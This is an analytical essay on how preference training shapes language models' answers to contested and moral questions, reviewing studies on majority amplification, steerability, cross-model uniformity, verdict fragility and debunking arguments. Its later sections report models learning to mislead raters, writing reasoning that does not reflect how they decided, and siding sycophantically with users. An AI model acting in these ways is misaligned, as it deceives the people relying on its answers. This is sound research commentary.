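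A Borda count measures how often an answer wins, but not how much the choice matters to anyone. In the paper's example, a company trains a chatbot for college applicants on feedback from its customers, most of whom have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grant less, which benefits the majority slightly but harms poorer students much more. The paper calls the raters' incomes "hidden context" because they influenced the raters' choices but were not in the data.

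The same rule can favour an answer that few people would put first. Suppose 40% of raters like an answer supporting immigration best, a neutral answer next and an opposing answer least. Another 40% rank them in the reverse order, and the remaining 20% like the neutral answer best and are evenly split on the other two. The neutral answer then gets the highest score, because 60% of raters prefer it to the supporting answer and 60% prefer it to the opposing one. If the model starts out equally likely to give each answer and β = 0.1, after training it would give the neutral answer about 97% of the time. This could be one reason assistants so often present both sides, although developers also train for that directly.

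Errors in the reward model's scores can have the same effect as real preferences. If two answers are equally popular but the reward model mistakenly scores one of them 0.3 points higher, a β of 0.1 turns that mistake into odds of 20 to 1 in that answer's favor. Such errors are plausible. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings from 25 people for each of several hundred answers to open-ended requests. Reward models' scores followed the average human rating less closely where people disagreed or found the answers about equally good. A model could therefore settle on one of several equally good answers because of a scoring error rather than any rater's preference.

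Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number, so that a wide range indicates disagreement. In preference data where some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, this method could detect where the two goals conflicted. It does not determine how the model should respond to a disagreement.

### Training on one side of a disagreement

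*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* tests whether one-sided training changes only a model's default answer or also its ability to give other answers. The researchers used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable options, such as planning a trip in detail or leaving it open. The questions fall into six groups, each based on a contrast between cultural values, such as individual choice and duty to one's group. For each contrast, they trained two copies of a model, one towards each side. They left all questions about work and family, and a third of the others, out of the training to see whether the effects would spread to them.

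They measured the default by asking questions without mentioning any values. To measure steerability, they told the model which value to follow. A question counted as steerable only if the model chose the matching option for both sides. These are the averages for Llama 3.1 on the questions kept out of training, after supervised fine-tuning and after a repair described below:

| | Before training | After one-sided training | After the repair |
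|---|---|---|---|
| Default on the trained side | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Steerable to both sides | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognizes which option fits which side | 76% | 11% | 94% |

On most questions where steering failed, the model also failed to identify which option belonged to which side, so unwillingness to give the other side's answer doesn't fully explain the failure. Further training on identification questions alone restored steerability and left most of the default in place. A developer could therefore keep a strong default without giving up steerability. But some of the recovery may be due to the similar wording of the identification questions and the steering instructions.

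The loss was also much smaller in free text. On a scale where 4 is balanced and 7 fully adopts the requested view, scores for answers supporting the untrained side fell from 6.28 to 5.12. A multiple-choice test alone would therefore exaggerate the loss, because the model could still argue for the side whose option it almost never picked.

Another experiment used reward models and varied the penalty. The paper reports the inverse of the penalty's weight, β, so its settings from 5 to 1,000 correspond to a β between 0.2 and 0.001. The model preferred the trained side's option on 52% of questions with β = 0.2, on 69% with β = 0.05, and on 86% to 96% with β of 0.02 or less. The share rose as the penalty weakened, as the formula predicts, but not by the predicted amount. On four of the six contrasts, the models trained towards opposite sides with β = 0.1 both ended up on the side that the starting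 model had favoured. The same β can be strong in one experiment and weak in another, because its effect depends on its size relative to the gaps between scores.

The researchers also simulated disagreement by reversing the preferred answer on a share of the training questions. With 25% reversed, the reward models still scored the majority's side higher on at least 92% of the training questions, including most of those with reversed labels. They had learned the general rule rather than the exceptions. With the weakest penalty, the default reached 93%, about the same as without any reversals (92%). With 45% reversed, it reached 70%. A reward model can therefore amplify a majority before the penalty has any influence. The experiment does not directly test the calculation in the 60/40 example, however, because the disagreement was across questions rather than between votes on the same question.

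It is less clear that a weaker penalty also makes a model harder to steer. In multiple-choice tests, steerability fell faster when the penalty was weaker (a smaller β). In free text, it fell with longer training, but the models with the weakest penalty ended up more steerable than most others. The multiple-choice results for these weakest-penalty models are also less reliable, because most of them gave less than 40% of their probability to the two permitted answer letters.

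Results were weaker on real political disagreements. On survey questions that divide very liberal Democrats from very conservative Republicans, one-sided training raised the default to 93% and lowered steerability from 46% to 31%. Recognition rose from 13% to 33%, so a loss of recognition can't explain the drop in steerability there. The researchers do not claim that their one-sided training resembles how commercial models are trained, which combines many goals.

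### A narrower range of moral judgments

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) compared the moral judgments of ten models with those of people. They collected 1,618 personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and 51,776 judgments from other users. A model rewrote each dilemma so that the tested models would be less likely to recognize it from their training. Each tested model then judged each dilemma as many times as people had, calling the behaviour acceptable or unacceptable and giving a reason.

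The models mostly matched people on dilemmas where nearly everyone agreed, but the gap between the models and people grew as people disagreed more. On the most divided dilemmas, the share of "acceptable" verdicts from the GPT models differed from the human share by about 34 percentage points on average. A model that always gave the same verdict on an evenly divided dilemma would be off by 50 points, so the GPT models were closer to always giving the same verdict than to matching the human split. They usually answered "acceptable".

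Combining the models did not restore the variety. When Russo and colleagues drew the answers from a panel of different models, the gap on the most divided dilemmas was still about 30 points. The average gap over all dilemmas was 22 points, compared with 25 for the best single models. If each model had its own firm view and these views differed as people's do, the gap should have been much smaller, so the models must share many of their verdicts. The study did not follow any model through its training, so its results don't show how much of this agreement came from post-training.

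The models also gave a narrower range of reasons. The researchers sorted the values mentioned in the models' and people's explanations into 60 groups. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of their mentions, while people's ten most common made up only 35.2%. Nine values were on both lists. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

These percentages combine all the dilemmas. Within a single dilemma, the difference was smaller. On a measure of variety where 1 means all values appear equally often, people scored 0.57 and models 0.46. Part of the difference must also come from comparing many people with a few models, since each person on the forum also mentions only a few values. Reddit users are also not a representative population.

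### Similarity between models

The best-known evidence that models from different companies give similar answers comes from creative and practical requests. Jiang and colleagues gave 100 open-ended requests to 25 models, 50 times each, and converted every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then scored how similar the lists were, with 1 meaning identical in direction. The average similarity between pairs of different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page about success, and models from different companies used some of the same phrases in an advertisement for phone cases.

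Whether a similarity of 0.8 is high depends on what it is compared with. Jiang and colleagues compared it with the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which is only 0.1 to 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that any two sensible answers to the same request will share a topic, vocabulary and format. They measured the similarity between answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as one calling time a river and one calling it a thief, and found that it was typically already 0.70 to 0.72.

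Some of the effect remains after this correction. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, compared with 61.2% of all pairs in one of the original tests. Schaeffer and colleagues also had a model label the content of the metaphors directly. When models were asked for a metaphor involving time, 90.2% of answers in the original data called it a river, as did 80.5% in Schaeffer and colleagues' own data from 15 newer models. But answers about time were among the least varied across the 12 topics they tried, and the river is a very old human metaphor for it. Neither study had human answers for comparison, so neither can show that models are more uniform than people. Russo and colleagues do have human answers, so their study is better evidence on moral questions.

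Users can undo some of the uniformity. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for metaphors in ways that encouraged originality, the share of the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. The number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and many more answers became impossible to classify.

### Why assistants from different companies agree

Most models learn from much of the same public text, which may be why the early base models resembled the same groups of Americans. Developers also use the same public collections of example answers and comparisons. Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared data, or training on text written by other models, may have caused the similarity they found, but they did not test either explanation.

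Shared comparisons probably don't make the models' answers uniform on their own. When Christian and colleagues gave identical training to reward models built on Llama and Gemma, the models kept different values unless the data set was very large.

Training on another model's answers, such as those in WildChat and Alpaca, can pass on its uniformity as well as its stances. A single assistant asked about immigration thousands of times would give much the same answer each time, so the training data would lack the variety that many human writers would supply. Jiang and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen models tended to be especially similar to models from other families. This could be because other developers trained on GPT and Qwen answers, or because GPT and Qwen simply give the most typical answers.

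Amplification could produce agreement even if companies shared no data. Suppose three companies hire separate groups of raters, and 55%, 60% and 65% of them prefer the same conclusion. If each model starts out evenly split and is trained with β = 0.1, the three assistants would give that conclusion 88%, 98% and 99.8% of the time. They would look nearly unanimous although each group of raters was divided. This requires only that the majorities fall on the same side, which is likely if companies recruit similar people or give them similar instructions. Pooling feedback from a whole population would not prevent this, because training would still amplify the majority view.

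No study described here varies these causes one at a time across companies. A direct test would be to train several assistants that differ only in their pretraining text, comparisons or example answers, and then measure how often they agree on contested questions.

### When uniform answers are right

Not every departure from the raters' proportions is a bias. If one answer is much better supported, a good model should give it every time. It should not tell 40% of its users that slavery was acceptable, even if 40% of raters preferred that answer. Amplifying the majority's preference can help with this. When 60% of raters notice a factual error and 40% miss it, a model that avoids the error 98% of the time is better than one that reproduces the raters' split.

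This defence can extend to contested questions. Someone who is 60% confident that the death penalty is wrong gives the same answer each time she is asked and says she is unsure, rather than calling it right four times out of ten. A model that chose its verdict at random would be no more open-minded than she is, and the verdict each user received would depend on chance.

But the defence works only if the uniform answer is the better supported one, and nothing in the training formula ensures that. The formula amplifies a majority preference in the same way whether the raters noticed an error, liked the tone or shared a prejudice. Uniformity also tends to hide uncertainty. Users who see a single answer cannot tell how often the model would have given another, so a model that gives one verdict 98% of the time can convey that the question is close only by saying so in the answer.

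### What pluralist proposals give up

Researchers have proposed several ways for one system to serve people with different values, including showing a range of views in a single answer. A user who asks about euthanasia would read about relief from suffering, personal choice, the sanctity of life and the risk of pressure on vulnerable patients. This gives users material for their own judgment and requires no information about them. But the answers are still uniform if everyone gets the same list, and they leave out a verdict, which the user may have asked for. Listing arguments together can also make a weak one look as good as a strong one.

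Another proposal is steerability, in which the model keeps a default perspective but adopts another when a user asks for it. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* gives the example of an assistant that suggests recipes with animal products until it learns that the user is vegan. There is little to object to in the case of recipes, but on a moral question, a fully steerable model cannot correct its user, because it reasons from whatever values the user supplies. Someone who wants to justify cutting off a relative can ask for a perspective on which this is fine. The people and animals affected by a decision usually aren't giving the instructions, so their interests count only if the user's perspective includes them.

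Steerability differs from sycophancy in that the user openly asks for a perspective and knows that the answer comes from it. The difference shrinks if the model infers the perspective from hints, as it would often have to in ordinary conversations, because it would then be adapting its moral advice to the user's politics without saying so.

A third approach is to make a model's answers to many users divide in the same way as a population's. To do this, Russo and colleagues draw a set of values that people often mention on the topic of each dilemma and prompt the model to reason from them. They report that this improved the match with human judgments by 64.3% and increased the variety of values by 13.1%.

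*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* builds the match into training, with a second penalty that grows as the mix of stances moves away from a target. If p is the share that a stance would have after ordinary preference training and q is its share in the target, the best solution gives the stance a share proportional to

p^(1 − α) · q^α, where α = λ / (λ + β)

Here λ is the weight of the new penalty and β that of the old one. In the earlier example, ordinary training produces answer A 98% of the time. With a target of 60%, equal weights lower that to about 90%, and making the new penalty's weight nine times the old one's lowers it to about 68%. The formula changes only how often each stance appears, not the relative quality of the answers within a stance. So far, the researchers have tried the method in only two small experiments, which moved the mix of stances closer to the target.

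Matching a population's mix of answers suits a model that has to predict a survey. But a model that gives moral advice this way could give two people with the same dilemma opposite verdicts by chance, which fails to treat like cases alike. The right mix of answers would also depend on how many people currently hold each view. A model matched to the opinions of Americans in 1850 would have defended slavery to many of its users. The training method avoids this problem in principle because the developer can choose any target mix. But a developer who departs from current opinion needs another reason to give one moral view more weight than another, and the method does not provide one.

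## Do models reach their moral verdicts for the reasons they give?

People usually decide how much weight a moral view deserves by examining the arguments for it. When asked whether it was wrong to break a promise, an instruct model will usually give a verdict with several reasons. The answer could read the same whether those reasons led the model to the verdict or the model reached the verdict some other way and then produced the reasons that tend to accompany it in text.

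A better test is to change the details of the case. A model that reaches its verdict for moral reasons should change it when a morally relevant fact changes, and keep it when only the wording or an irrelevant detail does. If a model judges that a man was wrong to lie to his wife about where he had been, it should revise that verdict if he was arranging her surprise party, but not if he told the lie on a Tuesday instead of a Monday.

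To pass the test, a model must both keep its verdict when a question is reworded and change it when a relevant fact changes the balance of reasons. A model that condemned every lie would meet the first requirement, and one that answered at random would often meet the second. Models also sometimes change their verdict when the same question is repeated. Let n be the share of verdicts that change on simple repetition, w the share that change when only the wording does, and m the share that change when a new fact changes which verdict the reasons support. For a model that responds to reasons, w should be close to n, m should be much larger than n, and the verdicts should move in the direction that the new facts support.

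On contested questions, people disagree about which facts are relevant. Someone who believes that an embryo has a full right to life will judge an abortion at six weeks much like one at thirty, while someone who ties that right to the ability to feel pain may not. A tester who decides which of them is right builds a moral view into the test.

One way around this is to change the case so that the model's stated reason no longer applies. If the model defends an early abortion on the grounds that the fetus cannot feel pain, it should give a different verdict, or at least a less confident one, for a fetus that can. A model that keeps its verdict and offers another reason may have had several reasons from the start. But if it does this whichever reason the tester removes, its verdict probably doesn't depend on the reasons it gives.

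### Moral performance and moral competence

The surprise party and the day of the week are examples from an article in UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, about a paper in *Nature* by Haas and colleagues (2026). The researchers, from Google DeepMind and several universities, distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations.

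The terms "competence" and "performance" come from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who separated a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language from the use of that knowledge. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that we often explain people's performance by their competence. If somebody speaks fluent Portuguese, we assume that she knows Portuguese. Haas and colleagues argue that we can't infer moral competence from a model's answers in the same way, because the model may be reproducing patterns from its training data. They call this the facsimile problem. Most published moral test questions appear in the training data together with the experts' commentary, so a good answer to a famous dilemma is weak evidence of competence. They therefore recommend new cases, with relevant and irrelevant details that testers can swap in and out.

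This fairly modest sense of competence doesn't require a model to care about anyone or to bear responsibility for its advice. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* notes that current models would fail a stricter definition that included motivation and concern for others. Joshua May, who co-wrote the *Nature* paper, told UAB Reporter that he does not think current systems are competent even in the modest sense, although future ones might be.

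Most existing tests measure performance. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, criticizes evaluations for focusing too much on whether the verdict is right and too little on the quality of the reasoning. *Position* (2026) adds that benchmarks mostly check whether models reproduce the spread of human values, and rarely whether they apply moral principles correctly in particular cases.

### Principled language in nearly every answer

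Some recent studies examine models' reasoning as well as their verdicts. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, including the trolley problem and the case of Heinz, who must decide whether to steal a drug that could save his wife. Each model answered under three kinds of prompt, for a total of more than 600 answers. Other models then sorted the answers into psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. People reason from punishment and self-interest at the lowest stages, from social expectations and rules at the middle stages, and from abstract principles at stages 5 and 6.

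Stages 5 and 6 accounted for 86% of the models' answers, compared with about 20% for people, who mostly reason at stage 4. Even the lowest-scoring model averaged 5.00. The average stage varied little between dilemmas, from 5.28 for a case about stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem. Kasat and colleagues conclude that the models do not adapt their reasoning to the problem.

That conclusion goes further than the measurement, because the stages describe a type of language, not a verdict or a particular argument. A philosophy lecturer who discussed all six dilemmas in terms of rights and general principles would also score near the top each time, but could still reach different verdicts for reasons specific to each case.

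Their other main finding, which bears more directly on the test, is that a few models gave high-stage justifications for actions that the researchers considered typical of lower stages. They call this mismatch "moral decoupling". It was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in two large reasoning models. Across all the models, though, reasoning and choice were clearly associated (Cramér's V of 0.61, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). It is also unclear how an action can belong to a stage, since Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and people can defend either choice in the Heinz case with low-stage or high-stage reasons.

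The paper's explanation is "moral ventriloquism", in which raters reward answers that mention rights, dignity and universal principles, so models learn to talk that way whether or not the principles guide their choices. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for this cause is only correlational. All 13 models had already been post-trained, so the study could not compare base models with instruct models, and the type of training had no significant overall effect on the stage of moral reasoning (p = 0.065). They also concede that the argument may be circular, because Kohlberg's highest stages resemble what preference training aims for.

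### The same verdict on different grounds

Two people can agree that an act was wrong and disagree about why. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, examined whether this also happens between people and models. Three human annotators and seven models judged each of 500 short items from ETHICS, an established set of moral test questions. For some items, the people and models also had to choose their reasons from a fixed list.

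Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the human majority's verdict on 88% to 89% of items, but their grounds for those verdicts matched less well. In one item, somebody asks whether you are supposed to pay cash at the toll booth and is told, "No because I stole this car." Every person and every model rejected the excuse. But two of the three people marked it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model marked it as morally wrong. The same difference appeared across all the items about duties and excuses. People most often chose "irrelevant" (37.9%), while the leading models most often chose "morally wrong" (57.0%). The models appear to have judged the theft itself rather than how it related to the question.

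People also differ from each other, and that changes how the result looks. For questions where annotators could select several moral principles, Machidon and colleagues measured the overlap between two sets of choices, meaning the number of principles in both sets divided by the number in either:

| Pairs compared | Everyday wrongdoing | Duties and excuses |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.420 | 0.265 |
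| A person and a model | 0.350 | 0.235 |
| Two leading models | 0.687 | 0.478 |

A model's grounds differ from a person's only slightly more than two people's grounds differ from each other. The models' grounds are more alike than people's are, which fits the narrow range of values that Russo and colleagues found in models' explanations. The five annotators had similar Central European backgrounds, so other people might have chosen differently.

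Machidon and colleagues call these expressed grounds because the ground a model selects may not be the one that produced its verdict. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, get a little closer to the cause by comparing the reasoning a model writes before its verdict with the justification it presents afterwards. They gave nine models 200 ambiguous dilemmas. Another model identified the main type of argument in each text, such as an argument from consequences or from an established rule, and then applied the critical questions for that type.

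The models defended themselves well, and defended their reasoning better than their justifications. But for every model whose reasoning was available, the reasoning and the justification used different types of argument on at least 20% of the dilemmas. Some of these mismatches may be harmless, because a text can contain several arguments and a change of emphasis could change which one counts as the main one. For Claude and Gemini, only summaries of the reasoning were available, and these may be inaccurate.

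Even a model's full reasoning may not show how it reached its verdict. Kasat and colleagues cite Chen and others, who found that reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 often write reasoning that does not reflect how they reached an answer. Changing the case and comparing the verdicts avoids this problem because it does not rely on the written reasoning.

### Do verdicts hold when only the wording changes?

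Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) ran the largest test of this half in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. They took 2,939 personal dilemmas from the Reddit forum that Russo and colleagues also used, and had a model rewrite each in 11 ways. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewrites and agreed that all kept the central conflict. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 2.5 72B then decided whether the fault lay with the narrator, the other party, both or neither. They could also decline to give a verdict.

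In a smaller sample, the researchers left the dilemmas alone and changed only the instructions. These are the average rates at which verdicts changed:

| What changed | Changed verdicts |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the same question, three times) | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail or sentence | 7.5% |
| A short added remark meant to shift blame | 10.8% |
| The point of view of the story | 24.3% |
| Explanation requested before the verdict | 22.8% |
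| Instructions moved to a separate system message | 22.5% |
| No instruction to give a verdict | 55.0% |

The models passed the easiest version of the test, since trivial edits changed no more verdicts than rerunning the unchanged story did. Retelling the story from another point of view changed about three times as many. This is partly excusable, because the retelling also removed the forum's vocabulary, and a reader may reasonably be more suspicious of a first-person account of a quarrel than of a neutral one. The researchers also adapted some instructions to the format of the story, which may have added to the effect.

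The order of explanation and verdict contains no information about who behaved badly, so that excuse doesn't apply to it. The 55% figure is less reliable because models that weren't told to judge often gave practical advice, and another model had to infer a verdict from it. When two people classified a sample of these answers, they agreed on only 66%.

In one case, replacing a single sentence changed the majority verdict. A man questions his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious, and ends by asking whether he was wrong. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When his account ended instead with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him. One called him "paternalistic", although his actions were the same in both versions.

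The flips were concentrated in cases like this one, where the models already gave inconsistent answers to the same question. A nearly undecided person may also change her mind over a small detail. But *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) cites work by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional context shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in cases with little ambiguity.

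Four reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, still changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the format of the task changed. Where the researchers could read this reasoning, they looked for signs that a model was checking its conclusion or considering another one. The verdicts agreed across all three formats in 37.9% of cases when these signs appeared in every format, and in 76.2% when the signs appeared in none. The models tended to recheck the same dilemmas, so difficult dilemmas probably cause both the rechecking and the inconsistency.

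### What models know about moral considerations

Zhu and Lazar think the pessimistic literature underestimates the models. They reanalyse MoReBench, a set of dilemmas for which professional philosophers wrote checklists of the points a good analysis should cover. In the original study, models wrote free-form analyses and missed many of these points. Zhu and Lazar object that this compares two different tasks, because a good essay on a dilemma follows one line of argument and leaves things out, while a checklist is supposed to be complete. So they asked the models to write checklists too.

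On a sample of 100 dilemmas, checklists by Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro covered between 83.6% and 89.0% of the philosophers' points. The same models' essays had covered between 68% and 72%. In a separate comparison using 11 models, the philosophers' checklists missed more than twice as many of the models' points as the models' checklists missed of the philosophers'. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the philosophers' checklists broke the benchmark's rule that criteria should be general. Rewriting them to follow the rule raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average.

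This is good evidence that models can identify the considerations experts regard as relevant, but weaker evidence that they can weigh them. The small Llama 3.1 8B covered 86.2% of the philosophers' points in its checklists, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, but only 53.5% in its essays. If listing considerations were all there is to moral reasoning, the small model would be roughly as good as the large ones. Zhu and Lazar accept that the two tasks differ, because they think checklists show what a model knows, while an open answer requires it to organize that knowledge into a sound argument. They treat the improvement after the rewriting as evidence that models can weigh considerations, but that inference depends on grading by a model and on what the revised checklists reward.

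A test case can also make the task easier by highlighting the morally relevant features, so the model doesn't have to find them. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) criticizes tests that do this. Real requests for advice, like the dilemmas on Reddit, mix relevant details with many irrelevant ones.

The optimistic and pessimistic findings are therefore largely compatible. Zhu and Lazar measure whether a model can name the relevant considerations when asked, while van Nuenen and Sachdeva measure whether its verdict stays the same after a change that should not matter. A model can know that a partner's autonomy is relevant in the tea case and still apply that knowledge only when the man sounds sure of himself.

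Neither study tests whether a verdict changes when a relevant fact does. The closest evidence in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's data comes from the short added remarks, some of which contain real information. The most effective of the remarks meant to shift blame to the other party was that this person had done the same kind of thing before. A narrator's bare claim of innocence slightly raised the share of verdicts against the narrator. A model that simply took the user's side would have treated both remarks as reasons to excuse the narrator, so the models seem to have distinguished evidence from self-defence to some degree. In Macmillan-Scott and colleagues' experiment, premises had a larger effect than loaded terms, but this result is harder to interpret because a new premise also suggests which side the user is on.

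A decisive experiment would use the same dilemmas throughout and separately vary the relevant facts, the irrelevant facts and the signs of what the user wants to hear. Kasat and colleagues propose a similar experiment that uses pairs of dilemmas in which the most high-minded answer conflicts with the right action.

### Why training may reward persuasive justification

Raters see the text of an answer but not how the model produced it. Two models could write the same answer to a dilemma, one by deriving the verdict from the argument and the other by choosing the verdict first and then looking for an argument to support it. Both would get the same score because the reward depends only on the prompt and the answer, so preference training has no direct way to favour the first model.

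Preference training could still favour the first model indirectly. A model that draws its verdicts from good arguments may be better at writing convincing answers to unfamiliar dilemmas, where the second model would sometimes argue for verdicts that have no good defence. Careful raters would notice and mark it down. How much this helps depends on how well raters can spot a weak argument for a conclusion they like. Raters also usually compare answers to a single prompt, so ordinary preference data doesn't reveal the failures in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, which appear only when someone compares answers to two versions of the same dilemma.

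*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) gave early evidence of this risk outside ethics. It found that training on human feedback made a model better at convincing people that its answers were correct without making it better at the tasks.

In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet of Google DeepMind tested whether a model rewarded for good moral arguments would also learn to judge better. They took 156 dilemmas from classic novels such as *Les Misérables* and used a logic program to check that in each one, as they had encoded it, a character could fulfil either of two duties but not both. A small model, Gemma-4 4B, argued each case from five ethical perspectives, including utilitarianism and Kantian ethics, and wrote eight answers each time. The model then compared its own answers in pairs for the quality of their argument,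 and the winning answers earned a higher reward.

The model judged arguments reasonably well. It compared pairs of arguments that people had rated for another project, and reached a stable preference on two-thirds of them. In 78.5% of those pairs, it chose the argument people preferred. Where people's preference was strongest, the figure was 93.3%.

Training changed how the model argued. Words such as "must" and "should" became much more common, while "because" and "though" became rarer. Its answers spent less time weighing one duty against another and more time deriving an obligation. The researchers then tested it on moral questions that had played no part in the training:

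| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Indirect, hedged advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Siding with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepting the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picking the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became far more decisive and less sensitive to the order of the options, an improvement on the wording half of the test. But it still sided with the narrator almost as often as before, even when the other party narrated the same conflict. It also accepted questionable framings more often and did slightly worse on the fables, the only measure with an agreed answer. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict uses the easiest premise available, the one the user supplied.

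A model can give the same verdict when the order of the options is swapped and still adopt whatever view of the dispute the user presents. Someone who tested only the effect of order would conclude that training had improved the model's moral judgment.

The experiment used one small model, trained once in each setup and serving as its own judge, so the results may not apply to human raters or large assistants. The rise in framing acceptance was small, though it also appeared when a larger model regraded the answers. Two variants of the training, one with synthetic dilemmas, also reduced order effects without reducing sycophancy. The experiment did not compare rewarding argument quality with rewarding the right verdict or rewarding responses to changed facts, and either alternative might have worked better.

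### What high ratings can and cannot show

People often think highly of models' moral advice. According to Zhu and Lazar, Dillion and colleagues (2025) found that a language model could rival an expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise. May told UAB Reporter that in recent studies many people preferred a model's ethical reasoning to that of The Ethicist, a *New York Times* advice column. In an earlier study, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, people rated a model's moral evaluations as better than those written by other people, although they could tell which ones the model had written.

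These results are useful if the question is whether people find the advice helpful. They can't separate the tracking hypothesis from the selection hypothesis, because both predict them. If a model responds to moral reasons, its advice should often impress people who respond to the same reasons. If training selected answers for approval, its advice should also impress people, since that is what the training rewarded. How far any observation should shift our confidence between two hypotheses depends on the ratio

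P(observation | tracking) / P(observation | selection)

Suppose high ratings have a probability of 0.90 if the model tracks reasons and 0.85 if it was selected for approval. Seeing high ratings would then move someone from even odds to about 1.06 to 1 in favor of tracking reasons. These numbers are illustrative, but any realistic ones would also be close together, because collecting ratings in effect repeats the comparisons that trained the model.

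An ethicist's reputation also depends partly on approval. But readers can compare what she says about one case with what she has said about others, and other philosophers look for cases where her principles fail. Researchers can test models in a similar way by changing the morally relevant facts of a dilemma. If raters would still prefer the old verdict, a model that tracks moral reasons should change its answer, while one that tracks rater approval should keep it.

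### The same test for people

People would not pass this test perfectly either. In the experiments by Cheung and colleagues, people also showed some omission bias and a small preference for answering "no", though less than the models did. The low overlap between Machidon and colleagues' annotators shows that people often give different grounds for the same verdict, and the philosophers who wrote MoReBench's checklists often broke the rules they were supposed to follow. It would be unfair to demand that a model's verdicts never vary with the wording, or that its explanation always match what caused the verdict, if we don't demand this of the people whose advice it might replace.

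A fair comparison would give people and models the same altered dilemmas. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested only models, so we don't know how many people would have changed their verdict on the man with the tea. The comparison is hard to run because a person who sees two versions of a story will probably recognize it and try to be consistent, while a model normally starts each conversation with no memory of the last. Researchers could avoid this by showing each version to a different group of people, but they would then learn how much the average verdict changed and not which individuals would have changed their minds.

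We can also judge people by their conduct, which is evidence we mostly lack for models. Someone who says that promises matter can show it by keeping one when it is against her interests, and over the years her friends can see whether she sticks to her principles when they are inconvenient. A model that gives advice in separate conversations leaves no comparable record, so a judgment about its competence must rely more on controlled tests. These can be much more thorough than tests of people, because researchers can give a model a thousand variants of the same dilemma without its answers being affected by boredom or by clues in earlier variants about the experiment's purpose.

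## If raters selected a conclusion, does that undermine it?

Suppose a model opposes the death penalty because raters preferred answers that opposed it. The conclusion could still be correct, since a claim's origin doesn't settle whether it is true. But learning the origin can remove someone's reason for believing the claim. Philosophers call an argument that does this a debunking argument.

### The belief pill

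Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, explain the idea with a thought experiment inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The discovery doesn't show that you are wrong, and one species of baobab does grow wild in Australia. But the pill would have given you the belief whether or not it was true, so you no longer have a good reason to hold it until you check.

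The best-known debunking arguments are about evolution. Joyce argues that our moral values come from an innate capacity that evolved to foster cooperation, so we can explain why we have them without supposing that any are true. Sharon Street argued in 2006 that there is no reason to think knowing moral truths would have helped our ancestors reproduce, so values shaped by natural selection are very unlikely to match those truths. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (Kahane 2011) sets out the general form of such arguments. The premises are that a belief has a particular cause and that this cause does not track the truth. The conclusion is that the belief is unjustified, though it may still be true.

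Most people have a stake in their own moral beliefs, which makes it hard to judge the argument fairly. Koon (2021), in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, therefore imagines aliens who feel a strong duty to stay out of certain forests. Visiting scientists discover that the ground there once contained radioactive thorium, which damaged the DNA in the aliens' reproductive cells. Natural selection favoured those who kept away, and the feeling of duty remained after the thorium decayed into lead. Koon thinks that once the aliens hear this explanation, they can no longer justifiably believe that the forests are forbidden, and most readers will probably agree.

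### A version for raters

The same form of argument can be applied to preference training. This is a reconstruction based on the evolutionary arguments, with C standing for any moral conclusion:

1. The model says C because raters approved of answers that said C.
2. The raters' approval did not depend on whether C is correct.
3. Therefore, the model's saying C is no evidence for C.

Dale and Saad write about evolution rather than raters, but they come close to this argument. They warn that an AI system trained to take debunking arguments seriously might question the values humans selected for it, because it would know that people often influence each other's values in ways that have nothing to do with truth.

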